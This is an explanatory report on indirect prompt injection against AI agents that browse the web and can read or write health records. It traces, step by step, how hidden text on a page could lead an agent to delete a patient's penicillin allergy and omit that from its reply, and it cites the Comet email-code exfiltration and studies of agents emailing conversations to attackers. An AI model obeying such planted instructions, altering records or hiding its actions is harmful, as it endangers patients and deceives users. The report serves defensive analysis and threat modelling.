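# Indirect Prompt Injection from Web Pages into AI Agents with Access to Health Records

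## How an agent comes to read both web pages and health records

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into material that the software will read later, such as a web page, and the model acts on them as if they had come from its user. AI agents are especially exposed because they take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is a language model working in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is complete. An agent that can only browse the public web has little private information to disclose, but one that can also open a person's health record can disclose their diagnoses, medicines and test results. If it has permission to write to the record, it can also alter or delete those entries.

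In January 2026, consumers in the United States became able to connect their medical records to a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health that month (Fortune, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, 2026), and Anthropic followed within days with Claude for Healthcare (Fortune, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*, 2026). Both companies also offer tools that operate a web browser.

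### The agent loop and its single stream of text

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that acts on some of that text. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and provides its inputs, such as the web address to open or the record entries to fetch. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it chooses its next step. The program then runs the model again on the longer context. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

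A little notation makes the weak point visible. Let *s* stand for the developer's instructions, *u* for the user's request, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the model's actions, and *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on for the results that come back. After *t* steps, the model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far:

next action ~ p( · | s, u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

If the last action was to open a web page, *o*ₜ is the text of that page. It appears to the right of the bar with the developer's instructions and the user's request, and affects the next action through the same computation.

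Before that computation starts, the software cuts all of this text into tokens (short fragments, often a word or part of one) and joins them in a single sequence. Developers add markers to show where the user's words end and a tool's result begins, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's preference for the user over the page is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

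Programmers found a cleaner solution to a similar problem in databases. A well-written program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so text typed into a search box cannot become a command. Language models in general use have no such separate channel for data. To summarise a page, a model must process every sentence in it, including any written as orders.

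### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions, either to divert the model from its assigned goal or to make it reveal those instructions. Perez and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of attack against GPT-3 and applications built on it. These attackers mostly worked in their own sessions with the model, which limited the harm to others.

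In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the name "indirect prompt injection" to attacks in which someone other than the user plants instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve. The attacker never needs access to the user's session. Their central argument is that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so a language model that processes an untrusted document comes close to executing a stranger's code. Language models that called tools were still new then. As background, the paper cites Toolformer, which trains a model to decide which tool to call and with what inputs, and ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions and their results.

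They sorted the ways of delivering an injection by how the text reaches the model:

- An attacker can leave it on a public page and use search-engine optimisation to bring the page up in results.
- An attacker can send it, for instance in an email that an assistant will process.
- An attacker can trick users into pasting it in themselves.
- An attacker can hide it in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

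Public web pages are the most important route for injected instructions to reach a health assistant that browses the web. Greshake and colleagues tested this route on the version of Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, and found that text on a page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see it. A patient who reads the same page as the agent may therefore notice nothing wrong.

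The paper also reports working attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications that the researchers built on GPT-4. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible against real products in 2023. The researchers describe their observations as qualitative and did not measure how often the attack succeeds, so their results give no success rate for the models of 2026. The paper's structural argument remains more relevant than its examples, because agents still put retrieved text and the user's request into one context.

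### What a health record holds

Software mostly exchanges health records through a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR breaks a record into entries called resources, each with a type that determines its fields. Four types are enough to describe an invented patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and has a recorded allergy to penicillin.

The allergy is an AllergyIntolerance resource, which has fields for the substance, whether the allergy is still active, whether a clinician has confirmed it, how dangerous a future reaction could be and what earlier reactions looked like. The warfarin prescription is a MedicationRequest, which gives the drug, the dosing instructions, the prescriber, the date and a status such as active, stopped or completed. Another field can mark the entry as reported information rather than the prescriber's original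 order, so a medicine that the patient mentions can appear in the same list as the ones a doctor ordered.

Measurements go into Observation resources, each with a value, a unit, a date and often a normal range. For someone on warfarin, the key measurement is the INR, a blood test of how long the blood takes to clot. An Appointment resource holds a visit's start and end times, the people taking part and a status such as booked or cancelled.

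Small edits to these fields can matter a great deal. If one word in the warfarin entry changes from "active" to "stopped", a program that checks new prescriptions against the patient's active medicines will no longer check them against warfarin.

### Access by token and access by browser

An agent can reach these entries through an official data connection. The patient signs in on the provider's own page and approves the app. The provider's server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the app sends with every request. Epic's *Patient Authentication* describes this process for patients whose providers use Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. They sign in with their account on MyChart, Epic's patient portal, and the app can then retrieve data such as lab results, allergies, medications and immunisation history.

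The scopes attached to the token determine what the app may do. In SMART on FHIR, the usual way of applying this sign-in method to health records, a scope such as `patient/AllergyIntolerance.read` has three parts: whose data, which resource type and what kind of access. A newer version of the notation replaces the last word with letters for create, read, update, delete and search, so `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` permits only reading and searching prescriptions. The server checks each request against the scopes and refuses any that fall outside them. The model's input and reasoning don't affect this check, so scopes are a firmer limit than any instruction in the context.

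But they only help if someone sets them narrowly. The company HealthEx gathers a patient's records from many providers through FHIR connections and passes them to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. According to Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude*, a patient who links an Epic provider finds the data sets already ticked and has to untick any they want to leave out. Someone who clicks through the form quickly will therefore share everything on it. The patient also authorises HealthEx to fetch records, and Claude to connect to them, for up to a year, but can withdraw sooner.

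The other way an agent can reach health records is through a browser already logged in to the patient portal. In this case, no scoped token limits the agent's access. The portal identifies the user by the login session, so the agent's clicks look like the patient's. The agent can do whatever the user can do there, which on a typical portal includes reading records, messaging the care team, requesting repeat prescriptions and cancelling visits.

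Such browsers are now ordinary products. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes ChatGPT working in the user's regular Chrome browser, where it can fill out forms and use sites the user is already signed in to. The user can review which websites it has permission to use. The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser with "site tools", which are functions that a website offers directly to ChatGPT and that also work within the signed-in session. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists data exfiltration and prompt injection among the risks and says that ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a website.

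OpenAI has also loosened a restriction on its cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, not the user's. At launch, the browser worked only on public pages and could not sign in anywhere, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's help-centre index, *ChatGPT*, now describes it as handling tasks "including on websites where you sign in".

### What products offered in late 2026

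Most official connections let an assistant read a provider's record but not change it. The companies are less clear about whether the assistant can open web pages in the same session.

| Product | Reads | Writes | Browses in the same session |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, for patients | Connected medical records, Apple Health, Android's Health Connect | Only its own profile of conditions, medicines and family history | Probably; OpenAI does not state it outright |
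| Claude with HealthEx, for patients | Records from linked providers | No write tool listed | Anthropic's tutorial does not address it |
| Epic plugin for ChatGPT, for clinicians | Charts that the clinician may already open | No | Medical search and public datasets in the same workspace; open web not addressed |
| Emmie, Epic's assistant in MyChart, for patients | The patient's chart | Not appointments or care-team messages, at Sutter Health | No web browsing described |

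ChatGPT Health cannot edit a provider's record or write to Apple Health or Health Connect, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. But it keeps its own profile, which a user can change in conversation, for example by mentioning that they have stopped taking a medicine. ChatGPT shows a confirmation after saving the change. It treats the profile as the patient's current situation, so a false entry could distort later answers. Users can choose among four permission settings, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and the default is "Allow low-risk actions". The document does not define which actions are low-risk.

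ChatGPT's design has moved towards mixing health data with other activity, including browsing. In the version announced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, an app needed separate permission to access health data even if the user had already connected it to ChatGPT for other conversations. Now users can draw on their synced data anywhere in ChatGPT, for example to find a restaurant that accommodates an allergy, as OpenAI suggests. The cloud browser can also combine actions on websites with information from connected apps; OpenAI's guide gives the example of tracking a parcel with details from the user's email. OpenAI is also bringing Health to "dots", proactive assistants that, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), watch apartment listings across websites or start a refund once the user approves. It is fairly safe to infer from these documents that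 a single task can both open an unknown page and consult the medical record.

OpenAI says that before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information, additional checks compare the disclosure with what the user asked for, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation. OpenAI also reports red-team exercises on connected health data, in which testers play the attacker, but gives no results.

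Claude for Healthcare reaches patients through the HealthEx connector, which Anthropic announced for US subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, although its tutorial mentions only Max. The connector's page, Anthropic's *HealthEx*, lists nine tools whose names all begin with "get" or "search", so the connector is read-only for now. The same page warns that Anthropic does not control which tools a developer offers and cannot verify that they will stay the same, so builders should recheck the list periodically. Claude fetches the data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Fortune reports that Claude requests only the categories likely to bear on the question, which reduces how much of the record is in the context at any moment but does not protect the entries the question requires. Other connectors can take part in a conversation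 about HealthEx data, but Anthropic requires the user to consent to each one.

For clinicians in hospitals, OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the connection as "currently read-only", meaning it cannot update records, place orders or message patients. But OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) says the plugin lets users review patient information in the same workspace as a search of outside text, which covers thousands of medical sources and nine official public datasets. These sources are selected, so planting text in them should be harder than putting up a web page.

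Epic has built Emmie, an assistant for patients, into MyChart, and says it can refer to notes, lab results and past messages. At Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, Emmie cannot schedule or cancel appointments or message the care team, according to the group's patient page *Emmie*. However, Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI-powered scheduling tool for patients* describes an Epic assistant that books appointments by text message. Epic's plans for 2026 also included having Emmie help patients review their medications before a visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*. Health systems can build their own agents with Agent Factory, a platform that HIT Consultant reports on, so permissions may come to differ between hospitals. Epic's terms of use hold outside developers solely responsible for their products, including for data that those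 products save to patient records incorrectly.

Independent developers have gone further than the large companies. OpenKP, a tool for members of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, connects their records to Claude or another MCP-capable assistant. It can also request a mail-order refill and send a non-urgent message to the care team, with a preview step for each. Whether the agent also browses the web depends on what else the user has connected.

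None of the four products in the table is documented as both browsing the open web and writing to a provider's record. A browser signed in to the provider's patient portal can give an agent the ability it lacks. For example, ChatGPT working in the patient's own Chrome can read a stranger's page in one tab and fill in a portal form in another, unless the user's settings, OpenAI's safeguards or the portal prevent it.

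### The example assistant

The invented patient's assistant has both abilities by design. Its five tools let it search the web, open a page, read the record, write to the record and send a message. Its access token has scopes for reading, creating, updating and deleting all four resource types in the record. The message tool can write to the care team or any other address. This is broader access than any official connection described above provides, and roughly what a small developer might set up to get every feature working.

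The patient has just been prescribed a new antibiotic and asks the assistant to check online whether it is safe for them and to update their medication list. The request is realistic. Fortune reports that at the press preview of ChatGPT Health, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, described checking an antibiotic against her own medical history while she was in hospital with an infection. She said ChatGPT flagged that the drug could reactivate a serious infection from years before. Her account shows why people want such checks, but a single case can't establish how well they work.

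For this patient the check depends on two entries in the record. Several common antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin and raise the risk of bleeding, and some antibiotics are themselves penicillins. If all goes well, the assistant works through the request like this:

1. It reads the allergy and medication entries and finds the penicillin allergy and the warfarin.
2. It searches the web for the new antibiotic together with warfarin.
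3. It opens one of the results and reads what the page has to offer on interactions.
4. It adds the antibiotic to the medication list, or holds off and tells the patient to speak to the prescriber first.
5. It reports back to the patient.

This job requires both the record and the web. Seeing the warfarin in the record makes the assistant's search useful, and looking up the drug makes the new list entry worth having. But at step 4, when the model decides what to write, its context contains the patient's allergies and medicines alongside the full text of a web page whose author neither the patient nor the developer has vetted. At that point, the model also has tools for changing the record and sending messages.

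## Tracing an instruction from the page to the record

Suppose the example assistant is checking whether the new antibiotic interacts with warfarin, and it opens a page containing an injected instruction to delete any penicillin allergy from the reader's health record. The patient soon gets a sensible answer about the antibiotic, but the assistant has also deleted the allergy entry. Getting from the attacker's text to that outcome takes eight steps, and the attack stops if any one of them fails.

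The attacker doesn't need to know who the patient is or that they have an allergy. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote injected instructions that contained no personal details and left the agent to tailor them to each user, using private information it could already read. The example assistant has the allergy list in its context, so it can find the matching entry itself.

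### Placing the text

Attackers have the most control on their own site, where they write both the article on antibiotics and the code behind it, but a new site has few readers. They can instead comment on an established article that already ranks well in search results, though a moderator may delete the comment or the site may strip out the formatting that hides it. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), text in comments and reviews works against every type of browsing agent, whether the agent reads the page's code or looks at a screenshot.

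Attackers can also buy adverts to put their text on pages they can't edit. The advertising network may reject the advert, or the agent's browser may block it. *AdInject* (2025) reports that attacks delivered this way succeeded about half the time even against defensive prompts that the researchers wrote with knowledge of the attack.

Injected instructions are already on the public web, but few resemble the one in the example. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Site operators had placed about 81% of them. Another 18% were in job adverts and other material that third parties had submitted, and less than 2% were in comments and other user posts.

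The researchers then added pages from two other sources, for a total of 15,387 injections. Most were meant to disrupt AI systems, stop them from reusing content or expose them as bots, and only 13 were meant to extract private data. The injections most similar to the example were 157 commands, some of them to delete files or database tables. These counts are minimums because the researchers searched for known phrasings and would have missed any site that shows its injected text only to AI agents.

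### Getting the page read

The assistant must then choose the attacker's page from the search results. Its query will probably pair warfarin with the antibiotic's name, so an attacker can prepare a page for that combination without knowing who will search for it. The attack fails at this step if the page ranks too low, or if the assistant finds what it needs in an official drug leaflet and stops looking.

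Experiments often leave this difficulty out. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages for every targeted query, although the attacker can't change the ranking or write on government sites or Wikipedia. Once a page is among the results, its position may not matter much. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, *SafeSearch* (2025) found that the position of an unreliable site made no substantial difference to overall attack success, though attacks succeeded most often when the site came first.

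### Converting the page for the model

A web page reaches the model only after software has converted it, and the choice of format determines which hidden text gets through.

| Format | What the model receives | What a human reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | The code of the page | Comments in the code, metadata, text hidden by styling |
| Plain text | The words with the code stripped out | White text on a white background, tiny text, text outside the visible area |
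| Accessibility tree | The browser's outline of the page for screen readers | Image descriptions, labels, some off-screen text |
| Screenshot | A picture of the page | Text too faint for the human eye |

Browsers build the accessibility tree, the least familiar of these, for blind users' software. It lists each element with its role and label, such as a link called "Home". *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. The shorter format appeals to developers, but it works less well on sites that neglect accessibility, and it may not show that a dialog box covers part of the page.

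Khodayari and Acharya classified 87% of the injections they found as invisible to a human visitor. Just over half were in HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information that the server sends before the page and the browser doesn't display. An injection in a header never reaches an agent whose browsing tool passes on only the page's text. Text in the body of the page is more likely to reach the agent. The most common way to hide it was to give it nearly the same colour as the background, but software that strips out the styling turns it into ordinary text.

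Khodayari and Acharya measured the effect of page format by asking 13 models to summarise pages with 100 different injections in them. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% on the raw server response, including headers. The researchers' explanation is that the code around a hidden instruction shows that it was hidden, and plain text leaves out that code. The figure for raw responses is low partly because 26% of those runs ended in an error, mostly from pages that were too long for the model.

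Screenshots remove text that the browser never draws, such as comments in the code, but a model can still read text in them that the patient can't see. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, reported on a demonstration by the browser company Brave's security team in which an image contained instructions too faint for people to notice. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent, read the instructions when a user pasted in a screenshot.

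Some agents work from screenshots alone, while others also receive a list of the buttons and fields on the page, as *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) explains. There is little evidence on which is safer. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) found that adding an accessibility tree to the screenshot substantially lowered attack success for nearly every agent tested, perhaps because models recognise an injection more easily as text. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) instead added the screenshot to the tree, and attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 8.7% to 10.5%. With about 105 trials in each condition, that difference is not significant. These results don't show that either format is a defence.

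### Entering the context

Many browsing tools cut off the converted text of long pages, so a comment at the bottom may be lost. Some agents never open the page and receive only the short summaries that a search engine shows under each link, so the attacker has to get the instruction into the summary. A developer can also have a separate model condense the page first, which may drop the instruction or pass it on in different words.

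In the example, the tool returns the whole page, so the injected instruction becomes part of *o*ₜ, the latest result. The context then contains the instruction along with the patient's request and the list of allergies.

### The model's choice

The model must now act on the instruction, and in most reported trials with ordinary web injections it doesn't. In the summarisation tests by Khodayari and Acharya, closed-source models followed the injected text in 0.6% of runs and pointed it out in about 25%. In six runs across all the models, however, the model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

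Those injections were mostly crude, but a careful attacker could write a more convincing one for the example. The patient has asked the assistant to change the record, so a call to the record tool doesn't look out of place. The instruction can also present the deletion as routine tidying before a new antibiotic. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) warns that clinically phrased injections can influence treatment decisions, and a large test of agents gives this concern some support. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found medical agents much easier to push towards a clinically plausible change, such as a more expensive drug, than towards an unnecessary disclosure of personal data. The researchers suggest that safety training covers explicit privacy rules better than medical judgement.

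Deleting an allergy falls between these cases. A model may carry out the deletion as a clinical correction, or reject it because the patient asked only about their medication list. Success rates for other actions cannot show which is more likely.

### The tool call

The model has the two things it needs to delete the entry, a suitable tool and the entry's identifier. The assistant read the allergy list at the start of the task, and each entry came with its identifier, so the model can request deletion of the AllergyIntolerance entry for penicillin by its identifier. If the assistant had read only the medicines, the model would have needed one more call to look up the allergy.

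The attack stops at this point if the agent has no tool for deleting or updating entries. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in health records, gives its agents tools to search records and to create entries such as medication orders and appointments, but lists none for deletion. An agent with only those tools could add a false order but couldn't remove an allergy. If it could also update entries, the attacker could have it mark the allergy as inactive, which could hide the allergy from prescription checks just as well as deleting it.

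The developer's software also sits between the model and the server. It could block the request or ask the patient to approve it, but the example assistant's software forwards the request without doing either.

### Why the server accepts the change

When the request arrives, the record server checks the access token that comes with it. In simplified form, the rule is:

accept the request if (the token is valid) and (its scopes allow this action on this type of entry) and (the entry belongs to the token's patient)

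All three conditions hold because the patient signed in, the developer asked for permission to delete allergies, and the entry is the patient's own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which establishes whether the rules allow it. The server checks both correctly and deletes the entry.

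The server can't determine who wanted the deletion. If an allergy test had shown that the patient could take penicillin after all, and the patient had asked the assistant to remove the entry, the assistant would have sent the same request with the same token. The two cases differ only in the assistant's context, which the server never receives.

Security researchers call this a "confused deputy", a term that *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) credits to a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. The deputy is a program that holds authority on someone's behalf and uses it for someone else. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user without permission to access the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

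The health assistant's case differs slightly from Hardy's, and papers disagree on whether it counts as a "confused deputy." *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases like Hardy's, in which the agent can reach something that its user can't. The patient in the example has permission to delete the allergy, so limiting the agent to its user's permissions would have protected the billing file but doesn't protect the record. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that does cover the example: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the traditional case, in which it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, from the agent's case, in which the doubt is about what that person meant.

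To catch the deletion, a check would need more information than a token carries. Surapani and colleagues propose tracking, for every tool call, who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the call came from. The record server has reasonable information about authority, because the patient approved the app and the app holds the token, but it has none about where the content came from. The researchers therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of the model.

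When the agent uses a browser logged in to the patient portal, the login session takes the place of the token. Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent gets around this barrier by reading the first site and then operating the second as the user would.

In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, described an indirect prompt injection attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser, which competes with Brave's own. The instructions were hidden behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, its assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in their Gmail and posted both in a reply to the comment. An attacker could then use them to take over the Perplexity account. Brave had reported the flaw in July, and Perplexity's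 fix seemed to work by mid-August, but Brave later found that it was incomplete.

The server can still stop the example attack if the token's scopes don't include deletion, or if the provider doesn't let patients' apps delete allergies. Most official connections are read-only, so the server would refuse the request. The example assistant's token includes the deletion scope, so its request goes through.

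### The final answer

The server confirms the deletion to the agent, and the confirmation enters the context as another result. The patient may object at once if the model's reply mentions the deletion, but has little reason to check their allergy list if the reply covers only the antibiotic. The injected instruction may include an order to leave the deletion out, but the model could also omit it without such an order, since the patient asked about a medicine.

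Chen and colleagues recorded an omission of this kind in a simulated telecoms company. A user asked an agent running on GPT-5.2 to summarise a technicians' forum thread. The attackers had planted a false internal note in the thread and tampered with the agent's tools. The agent refunded a gift-card order that wasn't refundable, then returned a normal summary of the troubleshooting points. Because concealment matters to attackers, the public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if it stayed hidden from the user.

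The attack can fail even at this late stage if the app displays each tool call as it happens or sends a notice of every change to the record. Ordinary software must send this notice, because the model that writes the answer has already read the attacker's text.

### The same page read by three agents

An agent that can only summarise pages cannot carry out the injected instruction to delete an allergy, because it has no tool for changing the record. An attacker could still use the page to corrupt the summary, for instance with a false claim that the antibiotic is safe with warfarin. The harm then depends on whether the patient believes the claim.

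An agent that can also read the record is more useful to an attacker, even if the record stays intact, because false advice is more convincing when the agent ties it to the patient's own medicines. Wang and colleagues measured a commercial version of this effect, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six models, including GPT-5, as simulated users. A product's supplier controlled only the text attached to its own product and gained no access to private data. Yet the injected instructions raised the share of simulated users who chose the product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. Real people may be less easily persuaded. The attacker could also try to make the agent leak data if it can send a message or open a web address the attacker chooses.

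If the agent can write to the record, the same page can cause a change that outlasts the conversation. The next doctor to prescribe for the patient, and any software that checks the prescription against the patient's allergies, will work from a record without the penicillin entry. This can happen even when the patient's request doesn't involve writing to the record. The telecoms agent and Comet were both asked for a summary, and they did more because they had the tools to do so. Builders should therefore judge the risk by what the agent can do in the session, regardless of what the user asked for.

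### Experiments on medical agents with web search

The closest published experiment to the first part of this chain appears in *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, April 2025). The researchers built a medical agent with two tools, a web search and an email account, and ran it on seven models released in 2024 or January 2025. They wrote one set of queries that patients or professionals might type, such as a request for the best children's cancer hospital in the UK, and another set for clinicians, on topics such as treatment guidelines. They collected real search results in advance and planted their attacks in simulated copies of the pages, so nothing harmful went onto the live web. They ran each experiment three times.

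They tried four kinds of attack:

- **False information.** The pages described an invented product or service, and the attack succeeded if the agent passed it on to the user.
- **Manipulated recommendations.** Text on a product's page called for the agent to put that product at the top of its list.
- **Stolen conversations.** Text on the page called for the agent to email the user's earlier conversation to the attacker.
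- **Harmful links.** Text on the page called for the agent to cite a malicious address as its source. A user who clicked on it got a browser window that froze and wouldn't close.

Average attack success rates varied widely between models and kinds of attack:

| Model | False information | Manipulated recommendation | Stolen conversation | Harmful link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 34% | 100% | 66% |
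| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 18% | 100% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 19% | 39% | 43% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 75% | 36% | not reported | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 12% | 34% | 30% |
| OpenAI o1 | 58% | 21% | not reported | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 | 30% | 7% | 10% | 24% |

The highest figures for false information are weak evidence of prompt injection. As the researchers describe the test, the pages contained made-up content but no instructions to the agent, so the agent failed by trusting a bad source. The test of stolen conversations is far more relevant to health records, because in it the agent read a stranger's instruction on a page and used a tool to send them private medical information. Both DeepSeek models did so in all 471 attempts. The result assumes that the user had already allowed the agent to send email without asking, just as the example patient has allowed it to change the record without asking.

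Qiu and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are more vulnerable, but their figures only partly support this. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did badly throughout, but OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, resisted false information and harmful links better than GPT-4o did. Llama 3.2 had the lowest attack success rates in every test, which the researchers attribute to its limited ability to follow instructions and use tools. A low rate can therefore mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attack, and such a model might also fail at the patient's request.

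The study covers only part of the route to the deleted allergy. A rough way to see this is to write the chance of a deletion as a product:

P(deletion) = P(page is read) × P(text enters the context, once the page is read) × P(model makes the call, once the text is in the context) × P(server accepts, once the call is made)

The researchers supplied the attack pages themselves, so their rates don't account for the difficulty of placing the text and getting an agent to read the page. They measured how often a model acted on the text once it received it, but they did not test deletion. The agent had no access to a health record and no tool for writing to one, so the study provides no evidence on whether a model would delete an allergy entry or how a record server would respond.

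Besides their telecoms case, Chen and colleagues ran harder tests on medical agents using newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with attacks that an automated system had refined. The attacks came through the agent's environment, such as tool results and clinical notes, while the user's request was innocent. They succeeded in 46.9% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 36.9% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 improved more at ordinary medical tasks, where the success rate rose from 66.4% to 86.1%, than at resisting attacks.

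Their results also include an allergy category, but it concerns prescribing a drug despite a recorded allergy. In one version of that test, the user told the agent to prescribe the drug without disguising the request, and Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 66.7% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 46.7%. These figures show that models can disregard an allergy when the user tells them to, but not that a web page would have the same authority. In the medical tests, direct attacks generally worked better than indirect ones.

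The last steps of the chain are the least tested. *PhysicianBench* runs on a working FHIR server that stores what agents create, but it was built to measure how well they do clinical work. MedAgentBench, another benchmark with a FHIR server and 100 patient profiles, confirms each new order without saving it, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). An experiment there can show what an agent tried to order, but the patient's record does not change. None of these studies follows an injected instruction from a public web page to a changed entry in a health record.

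## Listing the harms and judging how likely they are

An injected instruction could make the example assistant do more than delete the penicillin allergy. Before choosing defences, a builder needs to list the other harms, rank them and roughly estimate how likely each one is. The assistant's tools are the best place to start, because an attacker who controls the model's choices can do little except through those tools.

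### Going through the tools

The builder can ask what would happen if a stranger chose each tool's inputs, considering the tool first on its own and then together with the other tools.

The tool for reading the record doesn't change anything or send data to outsiders, but it becomes dangerous when combined with any tool that does either. The message tool can write to any address. The tool for opening pages can also leak data, because the assistant can put private details into the URL it requests, and whoever runs that site can read the URL in the server's log. An assistant that can read the record and browse can therefore leak the record, even if it has no tool for writing or messaging.

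The write tool can add a false entry, such as a medicine the patient has never taken, or falsify an existing one by marking the warfarin as stopped. It can also delete a true entry. The assistant's scopes also cover appointments, so it can cancel a visit, perhaps the one for the INR test that would show whether the antibiotic has strengthened the warfarin's effect.

The assistant can use the message tool to write to a clinician in the patient's name. If it falsely reports that the patient has stopped taking warfarin, a doctor might update the record. This would work even if the assistant's own access were read-only, because the doctor has permission to make the change.

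Giving dangerous advice requires no tool beyond browsing, since the patient reads the assistant's answer and may act on it. The last harm requires memory, meaning notes that an assistant keeps between conversations and adds to the context of later ones. Many assistants have this feature, but the example assistant doesn't yet. If the developer adds it, an injected instruction could store a false note, for instance that a test has ruled out the penicillin allergy. The health record would stay correct, but the assistant could rely on the false note in every later answer.

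### Ranking the harms

The table ranks the seven harms for the example patient, mainly by severity and then by how long each could go unnoticed. The order is a judgement, since no study has measured these harms side by side.

| Harm | Severity at worst | Reversibility | How soon someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the penicillin allergy | Very high: a fatal allergic reaction | Easy to restore, but only before a reaction | Perhaps not until a doctor prescribes penicillin |
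| Giving dangerous advice | Very high: serious bleeding | Easy to correct, but only before the patient acts on it | Hours or days, if symptoms appear |
| Adding or falsifying an entry | High: treatment based on a false medication list | Easy to correct, though other providers may hold copies | At the next careful review, perhaps months later |
| Planting a false fact in memory | High: the same bad advice in many conversations | Easy to delete once someone finds it | Perhaps never, as few users check the memory |
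| Leaking the record | Moderate to high, depending on what it contains | None | Perhaps never, or when someone uses the data |
| Messaging a clinician | Moderate: a wrong change to treatment | A second message can correct it | Days, when the clinician replies |
| Cancelling an appointment | Low to moderate: a missed INR test | Easy to rebook, perhaps with a delay | Days, from a cancellation notice or on arrival |

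Other patients would rank these harms differently. Someone hiding a pregnancy from a violent partner would rank the leak first, and someone who has waited months for a cancer scan would rank the cancelled appointment higher. Developers should redo the table for the people who will use their product.

General security scales are a poor substitute for this exercise. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, grades injections on the web by what the attacker wants. Its top grade, "critical", covers deleting databases and leaking sensitive information. Attempts to bias a model's output outside financial matters are only "medium", though a biased answer about a blood thinner could kill someone. The scale's examples of data destruction also differ from the example attack, because staff would probably notice the loss of a whole database quickly but could easily miss the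 loss of one allergy from a record.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) used a method that suits medicine better in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. Five clinicians discussed each scenario and agreed on one of three harm levels, considering the clinical consequences, whether they were reversible and whether regulators warn against the treatment. A small developer could do the same with a few clinicians and its own list of tools.

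### Why a silent deletion can be worse than a leak

A leak can't be undone once a stranger has read the diagnosis, and the patient may lose money, a job or a relationship as a result. A clinician can retype a deleted entry within a minute, but the danger to the patient grows until someone notices that the entry is missing.

Suppose that doctors consider penicillin for this patient λ times a year on average, at random moments, and that the allergy entry is missing for *T* years. The chance that at least one of those occasions falls within the gap is:

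P(at least one occasion) = 1 − e^(−λT)

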